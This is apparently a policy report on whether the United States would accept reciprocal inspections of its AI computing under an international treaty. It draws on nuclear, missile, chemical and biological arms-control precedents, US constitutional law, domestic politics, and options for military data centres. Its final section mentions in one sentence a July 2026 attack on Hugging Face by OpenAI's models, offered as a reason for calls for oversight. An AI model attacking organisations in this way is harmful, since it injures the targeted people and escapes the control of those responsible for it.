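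The larger US chip stock also makes cheating easier. If the world has 20 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI's figures for each country's share imply about 14.4 million in the United States and about 2 million in China. Inspectors who overlooked 1% of each stock would miss 144,000 in the United States, enough for one of the largest training clusters in use, and 20,000 in China. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Beijing could therefore reasonably ask for a more exact count in the United States than it allowed at home. Washington would reply that it knows less about China's stock because of smuggling and the uncertain output of Chinese factories.

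Which side loses most also depends on what the treaty limits. Unlike a freeze on chips, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP on training runs, as in MIRI's draft, would remove much of the American advantage. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach that ceiling in about 12 days, and both countries have far more chips than that. The United States could still run existing models for many more users, but its companies could no longer use their extra chips to train more capable ones. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their plan.

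For this reason, the side with more chips may be the harder one to keep in a treaty. The flexHEG authors built a simple model of when a state would stay. They found an agreement stable under three conditions: early detection limits a cheat's chance of winning the race to 75%, each side sees at least a 10% chance of catastrophe in uncontrolled development, and neither values winning at more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. These figures fit a simple calculation in which staying is worth 1 and both losing and catastrophe are worth nothing. Leaving the treaty is then worth

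0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01,

or almost exactly as much as staying.

Suppose Washington, with its larger stock, believed it had a 90% chance of winning. On the same assumptions, leaving the treaty would be worth about 1.2, and Washington would stay only if it put the risk of catastrophe at 26% or more. If Beijing gave itself a 25% chance of winning, it would stay even if it saw no risk. These probabilities are invented, and a real government would not value defeat and extinction equally. But the example suggests that a treaty with equal duties would depend more on how dangerous American leaders think AI is than on how dangerous Chinese leaders think it is.

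## What the United States has let others inspect on its own soil

The United States has sometimes accepted what it asks of others, letting foreign inspectors into reactors, chemical plants and a rocket-motor factory. The terms have varied widely. It offered far more civilian nuclear sites than inspectors ever visited, and kept the right to withdraw any of them. When Moscow accepted equal terms, the United States did too, even at missile bases. In 2001 it rejected an inspection system for biology that most other governments in the talks supported.

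### Johnson's offer

The closest precedent for the reciprocity gap in chip rules comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Negotiators planned to let a few states keep nuclear weapons and to make every other member accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that civilian nuclear material isn't going into bombs. In 1967 Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community, including West Germany, objected that inspectors would get in the way at their plants and might pick up trade secrets, while American competitors ran neither risk. According to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, attempts to write safeguards for nuclear-armed states into the treaty failed, and by the end of the year the dispute was a serious obstacle.

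President Lyndon Johnson answered on 2 December 1967 that the United States was not "asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". Carter (1978) quoted the line to senators in *International Atomic Energy Agency Message to the Senate Transmitting an Agreement*. Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities, public and private, once safeguards applied under the treaty, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". The American national security exclusion, a clause that lets a state keep sites or information of direct security importance out of inspection, comes from those words. Britain made a similar offer two days later. West Germany and Japan said publicly that the offers mattered, and the State Department credits the offers with bringing key industrial countries into the treaty.

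The offer covered more than 80 reactors, according to a newspaper report from that month in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. The IAEA had already inspected three research reactors and a power reactor in the United States from 1962 to test its procedures, as White-Horton and Lane describe in *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*. The offer was also a smaller concession than it sounded. The treaty left the United States free to make nuclear weapons, so inspectors could cause inconvenience but could not find the government in breach for making them.

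### How few sites the IAEA inspected

Turning the speech into a working agreement took 13 years, partly because of money. The committee that worked out the details, which included nearly 50 governments, realised that the United States and Britain were offering as many sites as all the non-nuclear states had combined. Inspecting every site the two countries offered would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget, even though both already had the bomb. Australia proposed full inspections only at plants that had advanced designs or were sensitive for international competition. This addressed the original complaint fairly well, since a German fuel maker cared about inspections at rival American fuel plants, not at an old research reactor.

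The agreement entered into force on 9 December 1980, after a unanimous vote in the Senate. The United States alone decides which sites are eligible for inspection, and the IAEA alone decides which of those to inspect. Inspectors must use the same procedures as in non-nuclear states and must not discriminate between similar American companies. But unlike non-nuclear members of the treaty, the United States can remove a site that becomes associated with national security work, and it can move nuclear material from an inspected site to an uninspected one.

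The list of US sites eligible for IAEA inspection has grown from just over 200 in 1980 to nearly 300, and the IAEA has selected about 20 of them, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *IAEA Safeguards*. White-Horton and Lane count 209 inspections at 14 sites between 1981 and 1990, or about 21 a year. Non-nuclear states received more than 2,000 a year, according to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a summary by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The United States therefore received about 1% as many inspections as the non-nuclear states, although it and Britain together had about as many eligible sites as those states did.

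From 1990 to 1993 the IAEA selected no American sites for inspection because it lacked the money. Inspections resumed in 1994, after President Bill Clinton offered plutonium and enriched uranium that the military no longer needed, and Washington reimbursed the cost. White-Horton and Lane count more than 600 visits to five Energy Department sites since then. By December 2020 the IAEA was inspecting a single American site, a plutonium store in South Carolina. Three commercial fuel plants and an enrichment plant submitted accounts of their nuclear material but were not being inspected.

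President Johnson had promised that the United States would share the burden that inspections placed on industry, but half a century later IAEA inspectors were watching surplus weapons material. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2013) writes that "political and economic realities" compromised the hope of equal treatment. The IAEA had little money and little reason to spend it on a country that was allowed to have nuclear weapons, so the United States was not mainly to blame.

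The most useful nuclear precedent for AI is the inspection of a plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, built to enrich uranium in gas centrifuges. The United States listed the plant as eligible for inspection in July 1983, and the IAEA selected it the next month. Until July 1985, inspectors could make a limited number of unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls. The United States allowed this even though centrifuges are commercially valuable and can produce material for bombs.

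### The Additional Protocol and a wider exclusion

After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned the extent of the nuclear weapons programme Iraq had hidden from the IAEA. Governments responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, which requires states to declare more of their nuclear work and lets inspectors visit more places. The United States pushed hardest for it, and many non-nuclear states urged Washington to accept it too. Washington agreed, provided it kept its national security exclusion. The U.S. State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) describes the American signature in June 1998 as a significant factor in many other countries' early decisions to accept the protocol. By the end of March 2002, 61 states had signed.

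The American version entered into force only on 6 January 2009. Its exclusion is very broad, and the United States has "sole discretion" to decide when it applies. Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues (2009), in *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States*, explain that the United States can invoke the exclusion without giving the IAEA a reason, and that it protects everything under the Defense Department's jurisdiction. Unlike non-nuclear states, the United States may also protect national security secrets through managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits, such as shrouded equipment.

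Congress wrote the exclusion into the U.S. Code in 2006, before the protocol took effect, barring the IAEA from any current or former Defense or Energy Department site that has direct national security significance. In its findings, Congress calls American participation "completely voluntary". The president also had to certify that every agency with a security interest in a listed site had examined it, according to a White House letter. World Nuclear News' *US Additional Protocol enters into force* describes the protocol as "largely symbolic" for the United States, which seems about right.

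Other nuclear powers accepted even less. Uribe and colleagues found that the United States adopted the full model text apart from its security provisions, whereas Russia and China cut the articles on inspectors' access. But China had three sites under the older kind of safeguards in 2019, and the United States had one, according to Hiroshima for Peace. Neither government has let the IAEA into more than a small part of its nuclear industry.

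The protocol also gave the Bureau of Industry and Security, which would enforce the chip mandate, a role in international inspections in the United States. The bureau's *Additional Protocol Regulations* set out how certain private nuclear companies report their activities and admit IAEA inspectors. The bureau would therefore have some experience to draw on if a treaty required it to bring foreign inspectors to an American data centre.

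### Soviet inspectors in Utah

The United States accepted a much more intrusive arrangement with its main enemy. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official history, describes how the treaty let each side station up to 30 resident inspectors at one factory in the other's country. The American inspectors went to Votkinsk, a closed city more than 1,000 km inside the Soviet Union, where workers had assembled the SS-20 missile. The Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the Pershing II.

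The treaty took effect on 1 June 1988. A Soviet team of 22 men arrived in Utah on 2 July, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, and began watching the plant around the clock three days later. By mid-October the inspectors and their American escorts had wired up a monitoring post beside the gate. The two governments agreed that the host country would build permanent housing at the visiting country's expense. The Soviets chose a five-acre site in West Jordan, Utah, from two options.

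The two teams had equal rights but different work. Inspectors at Votkinsk had to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. Officials there spent some of their first meetings discussing whether each side was treating the other's inspectors equally well. A joint commission in Geneva dealt with problems from both factories. The monitoring continued until 31 May 2001, nearly a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed, according to DTRA.

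The United States got a great deal in return. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, and the United States destroyed 846. American teams also carried out 452 shorter inspections in the treaty's first years, and American escorts received 270 foreign teams at US sites at home and in western Europe, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

### Equal quotas under New START

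New START, which took effect in 2011, capped each country's deployed strategic warheads at 1,550. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*, citing the State Department, reports that each country could conduct 18 inspections a year. In one kind of inspection, inspectors chose a single missile at short notice and counted its warheads. The host country could cover the warheads to hide their design, but inspectors had to be able to see how many there were, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Negotiators even specified the "two rolls of adhesive tape" that inspectors could bring, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

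These were working military sites, the kind that the nuclear safeguards agreement kept off limits. The United States opened them because it could make the same visits in Russia.

Both governments stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. Ritter (2022), a former weapons inspector, describes how Russia closed its sites to inspectors in August 2022 and accused the United States of seeking a one-sided advantage by keeping Russian inspectors out. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, says instead that Washington wanted both sides to resume inspections and Russia refused. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's part in the treaty's checks, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia's complaint about access may have been sincere, but equal access alone would evidently not have brought the inspectors back.

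The United States responded by withholding its own data and blocking Russian inspections, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*. The State Department later said Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024, an uncertainty that inspections were meant to reduce.

In September 2025 Moscow offered to keep to the limits for one more year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea but apparently never replied to Moscow, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

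### Warrants for chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closer to an AI treaty in one respect, because it covers ordinary private industry. It bans chemical weapons for every party, with no exception for any group of states, and lets international inspectors visit commercial plants to check that nobody is making them.

Congress passed a law in 1998 to fit these inspections into the American legal system. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority to conduct inspections*, an inspector can enter only after the US National Authority, the government's office for the convention, authorises the visit. If the owner refuses, the government can ask a judge for a warrant, submitting a sworn statement and the international body's reasons for choosing the plant. If the statement meets the U.S. Code's requirements, the judge "shall promptly issue" an administrative warrant. A company that refuses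 therefore gets some judicial review but has little chance of keeping inspectors out.

The president has much more power to do so, because another section of the U.S. Code lets him refuse any inspection in the United States that he decides may threaten national security. He may also object to individual inspectors, and no court can review his objection. By most accounts, the Senate had already insisted in 1997 that samples taken in the United States stay in the country for analysis, so foreign inspectors would have to rely on laboratories there.

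The convention contains no general right to refuse inspections. Congress gave the president the power to refuse them on its own initiative, and other parties could do the same for their leaders. If Congress passed a similar law for an AI treaty, that would invite China to pass one too, and each leader could then keep inspectors out of whichever data centre the other most wanted to see.

### The biological weapons protocol

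The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, has no inspection system. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add one. The final draft combined declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected cheating. It would have applied to American laboratories on the same terms as those of other members.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not support the draft and that no modification could make its methods work (U.S. State Department, 2001). He said the draft would "do little" to deter states seeking biological weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. He also objected that inspectors could expose companies' confidential information and American research into protection against biological attack.

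In biology, the same inspections can be too weak to catch a cheat and too intrusive for an honest company. A laboratory can use much of the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon, so an inspector might learn a company's valuable methods and still not know whether anyone had misused them.

More than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks had backed the draft protocol as a basis for agreement, and its supporters thought it protected legitimate secrets well enough. Two weeks earlier, another American witness, James Leonard, had told Congress that the protocol was imperfect but that finishing it would enhance American security, according to a note to Mahley (2001) in *The Biological Weapons Convention*. After Washington pulled out, few governments wanted to continue without it, and the negotiators could not even agree on a final report, according to the Acronym Institute (2001). Some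 analysts think the talks would have failed anyway, because a few states wanted to use them to weaken the convention.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who faced inspection | What stayed out | What Washington gained | Was the other side bound equally? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards agreement, 1980 | About 20 of nearly 300 eligible civilian sites | Anything of direct national security significance | German and Japanese acceptance of the NPT | No; non-nuclear states had to open all peaceful nuclear activities |
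| Additional Protocol, 2009 | More civilian nuclear sites and research | The same, at Washington's sole discretion | Wider acceptance of stronger inspections abroad | No; stricter for non-nuclear states, looser for Russia and China |
| INF Treaty, 1988 | A rocket-motor plant and missile sites | Sites and weapons outside the treaty | Residents at Votkinsk and proof that Soviet missiles were gone | Yes |
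| New START, 2011 | Nuclear missile and bomber bases | Warhead design, under covers | Warhead counts inside Russia | Yes, until inspections stopped |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Private plants and government sites | Any site the president refuses to open | Inspections in every other party | Yes under the treaty, less so under American law |
| Biological weapons protocol, 2001 | Nobody; Washington rejected it | – | Secrecy for biodefence and industry | It would have been |

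### What carries over to AI computing

Each time the United States let inspectors in, it wanted something that other governments could withhold. Johnson made his offer because the countries complaining about unequal treatment, including West Germany, could still stay out of the NPT. Moscow could have kept Votkinsk closed. The same reasoning applies to an AI treaty, since only Beijing can open Chinese data centres. But under the export mandate, Washington can require checks in Malaysia without offering any in Virginia, because a Malaysian company that wants Nvidia chips has few alternatives.

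The national security exclusion would work badly in an AI treaty. It did little harm to nuclear safeguards because the United States was allowed to make bombs at the excluded sites. But if a treaty limited everyone's AI training, an excluded data centre would be the obvious place to break the limit, and China could claim the same exclusion. Excluding just 5% of the 14.4 million H100 equivalents estimated to be in the United States would exempt 720,000, about seven times as many as in one of the largest training clusters described earlier.

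Civilian and military uses are also harder to separate in computing than in nuclear power. A reactor that supplies a city does not quickly become a weapons plant, but a cloud company can rent the same chips to a drug maker one week and to the Pentagon the next. Under the nuclear agreement's rules, the United States could remove that data centre from the list when the Pentagon started using it.

New START offers a better model for military computing. Its inspectors entered secret bases but saw only what they needed to count. An AI inspector could similarly count racks behind screens, or receive a short signed statement from an isolated site, as some of the designs described earlier propose. These methods would need to work about as well as a cover over a warhead, and the ones for checking what a chip is computing don't yet work that well.

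The American record therefore gives more reason to expect Washington to accept a count of its chips than checks on their use. Chips, like missiles, are physical objects with serial numbers, and an inspector who finds one can identify it, although chips are far easier to smuggle. Determining what a chip has been used for is closer to the problem in biology, where the same equipment serves permitted and forbidden work, and where Washington refused inspections. An inspector who studied a training run might learn how a company built its best model, and anyone who copied the model would have most of what the company owned. One possible safeguard comes from the nuclear agreement, under which the IAEA must be prepared, if Washington asks, to examine especially sensitive design information on US premises instead of receiving a copy.

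Private ownership is a smaller obstacle to inspection than it looks. Under American law, foreign inspectors can already enter private chemical plants, with a warrant if necessary, and the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power are easier to deal with than the whole chemical industry. But nuclear plants already had a federal regulator that knew where their material was, and Congress has set up nothing similar for AI chips in the United States. The scale would also be new, because the IAEA has inspected about 7% of the eligible American nuclear sites in 40 years, whereas an AI treaty meant to rule out one large secret training run might need to account for more than 99% of the chips.

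An AI treaty would also need to move faster than the nuclear agreements did. The Additional Protocol took ten and a half years from signature to entry into force in the United States. The INF Treaty took about six years to negotiate, but Soviet inspectors were in Utah within seven months of its signature. If an AI treaty were signed in 2027 and followed the Additional Protocol's timetable, it would bind the United States in about 2037, after most of the chips it was meant to cover had been scrapped.

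## Whether Washington would accept checks on its own AI computing today

American law would slow inspections of commercial AI data centres but would not prevent them. The larger obstacle is political. In 2023 the federal government ordered companies to report their largest computing clusters, but it dropped the order fifteen months later. At military sites, inspectors might also learn things that weaken the country's defences, yet a treaty with a low limit on training could not safely exempt those sites.

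### Warrants, trade secrets and the Senate

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and it protects business premises as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that a federal safety inspector needed a warrant to enter an Idaho plumbing company over its owner's objection. But the inspector could get one by showing that the government had picked the company under a neutral plan, without evidence that it had broken a rule. Under an AI law, the government could select data centres for inspection in the same way.

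The Supreme Court lets inspectors enter without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it listed four (liquor, guns, mining and car junkyards) and refused to add hotels. It would probably refuse to add data centres too, since Congress has barely regulated what happens inside them. A treaty could not remove the warrant requirement. Four justices wrote in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement cannot override constitutional rights, and later courts have accepted the principle.

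A warrant is better suited to a visit to count serial numbers than to a sensor that records for years. Checking what the chips are doing also affects the cloud company's customers, whose files are on the machines. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits when a cloud company may give those files to the government. Congress could amend that law or make inspection a condition of federal cloud contracts, though the condition would not cover companies without such contracts. A location check avoids most of these problems because it reveals nothing about a customer's work.

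Trade secrets could make inspections expensive. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated a company's trade secrets as property, so the government may owe compensation if it promises to keep them confidential and then discloses them. A leading developer's training methods could be worth billions. Treaties tend to give international inspectors immunity from lawsuits, which would leave the company with nobody to sue. Congress dealt with this for chemical plants in 1998 by letting owners sue the US government over losses that the inspectors cause. It could do the same for data centres, but compensation would not make a stolen model secret again. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own proposed treaty.

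A treaty also needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 attend. Republicans won control with 53 seats in 2024 and lost at least seven in November 2026, according to *Τραμπ στο CBS*, a report on the Greek news site enikos.gr. If that is the net loss, Democrats and their allies will have at least 54 seats in January and would need up to 13 Republican votes. That may be possible, since 13 Republicans voted for New START in 2010 at the request of a Democratic president. A Republican president who wanted a treaty could presumably persuade more.

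The president could instead send an agreement to both chambers as ordinary legislation, as Richard Nixon did with an interim agreement on nuclear missiles in 1972. Passage requires a simple majority in the House and usually 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. Both routes require a president who wants the agreement.

### Washington's record with its own companies

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came close to a treaty declaration for the largest commercial sites. It told companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision often used for training, so the threshold was

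10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 chips

at one site. When Biden signed the order, probably no company had that many in one place. Developers also had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, along with the results of its safety tests.

Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, so it didn't need a vote in Congress. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before the rule was final, and didn't issue a fuller AI order of his own until June 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026).

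A president can therefore set up a domestic register quickly, and the next one can abolish it with a signature. A Chinese negotiator would want something more durable, such as a law. The reports would also have gone only to the US government, so Beijing would have learned nothing from them.

US states have been more willing than Washington to regulate AI developers, but they have not asked for chip counts. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. That December, Trump signed an order creating a task force to sue states over their AI laws and asking his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. Hendrix (2025) explains in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* that the order bars the advisers from proposing to override state laws on "AI compute and data center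 infrastructure", apart from general permitting reforms. Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else, could perhaps require their owners to declare the chips inside without conflicting with the planned federal law, though the task force could still sue.

The companies have voluntarily offered some oversight. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six of them signed an accord that provides for internal and external reviews of AI. No court can enforce the accord. The signatories included Google, Meta and Nvidia but not Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle, which are three of the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power.

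In a 12 September essay calling for slower AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. An evaluator working inside a developer could learn far more than an inspector who counts chips. If the two companies keep their promises, they will find it hard to argue that a chip count would expose their secrets. They could still object to the inspectors, because a treaty might send some from China, whereas the companies would presumably have a say in choosing their own evaluators.

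### Trump, the new Congress and the voters

Trump replied to Amodei and his supporters two days later. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Later that month he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

In November, after his party lost the midterm elections, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails," provided the United States did not fall behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). A treaty that held China to the same limits could in principle meet that condition. But Trump had taken the opposite position eight weeks earlier, and he might accept guardrails but still refuse to admit Chinese inspectors.

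Trump doesn't seem to object to government power over AI companies as such. In the same September post, he boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and The Korea Times notes that the government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. He appears to prefer deciding case by case. A treaty would take some of those decisions away from him, and he may mind that more than the inspections.

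The new Congress could learn a good deal without Trump's help. CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) points out that Democrats will gain control of budgets, hearings and subpoenas. A committee could subpoena Nvidia's American sales records and compile a rough list of who owns which chips, without inspections. Passing a law that imposes a permanent duty is harder. If Trump vetoed it, supporters would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override him. Republicans won 220 House seats in 2024 and have since lost more than 40, so Democrats would need the votes of up to about 35 of the remaining Republicans.

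Polls are of limited help here because pollsters have often asked Americans whether they want AI regulated, but seldom, if ever, whether they would let Chinese inspectors into American data centres in return for access to Chinese ones. Many voters oppose the construction of new data centres and worry that AI will take jobs. They may have little sympathy for a cloud company that complains about inspections, but they could still oppose letting Chinese inspectors in.

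### Foster's plan to license chips

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, co-sponsors the Chip Security Act and wants to go further. According to the news site Infobae, he plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

It is unsettled whether the bill will cover chips in the United States, because Foster's statements support both readings. Reuters reported that in 2025 he planned to stop chips from starting up if they were "not properly licensed under export controls". Chips that stay in the United States need no export licence, so that version would presumably not have covered them.

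In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Foster says licences will be necessary in countries with "intermediate levels of trust", whereas one can "kind of trust" Google in the United States. But his example of how a licence would help officials involves an American, Elon Musk. If Musk decided he no longer had to report what his chips were doing, officials could raise the matter when his licence came up for renewal. That would work only if the licence covered chips run by an American company, and Musk's largest data centres are in Tennessee. Foster seems to want licensing in the United States eventually, though he may not put it in his first bill.

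In his scheme, the chip would check its licence each time it started, using a built-in clock that the owner could not change, and would not run if the licence had expired. Owners might renew the licence every six months. This would work as a kill switch, which the Chip Security Act does not include.

Foster also wants several democracies to share the power to issue licences, because he doubts that other countries would let Trump decide alone. In his example, six countries each hold part of a cryptographic key, and any four can issue a licence. If the United States were one of the six, three of the others could together block a licence for a data centre in Virginia, because only three parts would remain. American officials have never offered foreign governments comparable power over commercial computing. China would hold no part of the key, so it would have no more control than it has now.

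The coalition behind the Chip Security Act would probably not hold together for a version that covered chips used in the United States. Foster says he and Tom Cotton, the Act's lead sponsor in the Senate, agree on "approximately nothing" else.

A smaller part of Foster's plan would be more useful for a treaty and much easier to accept. He suggests placing a trusted device inside each data centre to count the chips, using the same timed challenges as a landmark server. A reply within 10 microseconds would put the chip no more than 1.5 km away. In principle, the device could query 100,000 chips one at a time in about a second. It would not be able to stop the chips, and it would miss any that were not connected.

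### Why military sites are harder

The government can admit inspectors to the Pentagon's own buildings without violating the Fourth Amendment, but it holds back for fear of helping an enemy. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this fear explains why rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, even when both would save money. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens that state's security.

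The argument can be put as an inequality. Let *A* be the least information that would assure the other side, and *S* the most that the inspected state can safely reveal. An agreement is possible only if

*A* ≤ *S*.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three settings: Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. As the Iraqi case shows, inspectors who can go anywhere to look for hidden weapons can also learn how a regime protects itself, and its enemies could use that knowledge in an attack.

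For missiles, *A* can be small, since a count of covered warheads reveals little beyond compliance. For AI, *A* depends on what the treaty restricts, because a cap on the number of chips requires only a count, while a limit on training requires evidence of how the chips have been used. At a military site, that evidence might reveal which signals an intelligence agency was analysing or how well a targeting system worked, so *S* is low.

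In a later article, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe identify two features that make a technology hard to control. The first is that its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, so inspectors have to look more closely, which raises *A*. The second is that it is used throughout both the armed forces and the civilian economy, so close inspection exposes more, which lowers *S*. AI computing has both features. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle provide cloud services to the Pentagon, including for classified work, under a contract awarded in 2022.

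Both *A* and *S* can change, however. Better technology could lower *A*, for instance by letting an isolated site prove its compliance with a short signed statement. How much a government thinks it can safely reveal depends on what else it fears. A president who thought uncontrolled AI might kill millions of Americans would accept a greater risk of espionage to prevent those deaths.

### What an exempt cluster could train

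Washington's usual answer to the problem has been to exclude sites of direct national security importance. Suppose an AI treaty did that, and the Pentagon had a single exempt site with 100,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run uses about 40% of that capacity. In 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, the site would perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 10²⁶ operations.

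That is about 100 times the ceiling in the MIRI treaty. The site could train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, in little more than a day.

Koopmanschap and Barten collect the training limits from three other proposals. *Building the Pause Button*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10²⁵ operations. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both set the limit at 10²⁷. The table applies the same assumptions to each limit.

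| Proposal | Training ban starts at | Time for 100,000 exempt chips to reach it | Exempt chips that would stay below it for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 7 hours | 79 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 3 days | 790 |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 289 days | 79,000 |

These figures are cautious. MIRI's numbers for small clusters, given earlier, imply that each chip does about two and a half times as much useful work, which would shorten the times and reduce the safe number of chips accordingly.

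Under the strictest proposal, exempting even two racks of modern chips could defeat the treaty within a year. Under the two most lenient ones, an exempt site could be large and still fairly harmless if it were the only one. But if 5% of American capacity were exempt, the 720,000 chips in the earlier example could together reach 10²⁷ operations in about 40 days. Miotti and colleagues also limit a cluster's speed to 10¹⁹ operations a second, and Aguirre limits it to 10²⁰. The hypothetical Pentagon site runs at 10²⁰, which is ten times the first limit and equal to the second.

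### Four ways to treat military sites

Negotiators have options between complete secrecy and an open door.

| Option | What it hides | What it reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exclusion | Everything | Only what satellites and spies can find | The exempt sites can break the treaty |
| Declared totals | Locations, layout and use | How many chips the military has | A false total is hard to catch |
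| Managed access | Code, data and anything else under covers | Location, number and type of chips | Inspectors still don't see what the chips compute |
| Checks at the boundary | Everything inside the building | Power use, volume of network traffic, deliveries | Training looks much like other heavy computing |

*Declared totals* would reveal less than any other option except full exclusion. China could check an American total by adding up the chips that factories had made and subtracting those at declared civilian sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million of the world's AI chips would remain unaccounted for even after researchers had traced most of the others to an owner, so a declaration that left out 100,000 chips could easily go undetected. The method would work better for new chips if monitors followed each one from the factory.

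*Managed access* would let inspectors count racks behind screens, as they counted covered warheads. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, suggests checking the building against its declared design, as IAEA inspectors do at nuclear plants. This could expose a hidden room full of chips, and inspectors could do much of it before any secret work began. The military would have to reveal where the site was, which would help an enemy plan an attack. That matters little for a large site, which satellites can probably find anyway, but a small hidden one would lose its main protection.

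*Checks at the boundary* would keep foreign inspectors out of the building. The simplest example is a power meter on the supply line. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply about 1 kilowatt per H100, including cooling, so the last column of the earlier table can be read in kilowatts. Under a limit of 10²⁷ operations, a site whose supply was capped at 79 megawatts could not break the treaty within a year, whatever it was computing. Under MIRI's limit, the cap would be 79 kilowatts, less than one modern rack uses.

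A government could get around a power cap by dividing a training run among several sites or spreading it over several years. Newer chips also do more work for each kilowatt, so the caps would have to fall over time. A rival might also learn from a meter when the military was unusually busy, perhaps just before an operation. Even so, the calculation suggests a way out of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. The higher a treaty sets its limit on training, the less a military has to reveal to show that it is complying, though a higher limit also allows more dangerous models.

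Every option except full exclusion would be easier if military AI had its own buildings. Scher and Thiergart suggest that states should not put AI chips in the same data centre as other computing, because mixing them makes power readings hard to interpret. They think states could make this change within one to two years. They also suggest keeping AI data centres off military bases, where inspectors might see sensitive things unrelated to AI. With separate buildings, the Pentagon would lose some of the flexibility it gets from sharing commercial clouds.

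### Which duties the United States might accept

A legal duty to report the largest commercial clusters looks acceptable now, at least to the incoming Congress. Companies would submit figures rather than admit inspectors, which avoids most of the Fourth Amendment problems, and the 2023 order could serve as a model. Trump might veto it, but it would barely slow American developers in the race with China. Checking which chips are present at a few volunteer sites would be even easier to accept. Beijing would learn something from either measure only if Washington chose to share the results.

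Washington would accept foreign inspectors in commercial data centres, a binding limit on training or any foreign count of military chips only if its leaders came to see AI itself as a greater threat than China. The July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not convince them. It helped persuade several of the industry's leaders to ask for more oversight, but the president called the effort a conspiracy. A worse incident might change his mind, or his successor might take a different view. The legal work could then be quick, because the chemical weapons law already shows how to combine foreign inspections with American warrants.

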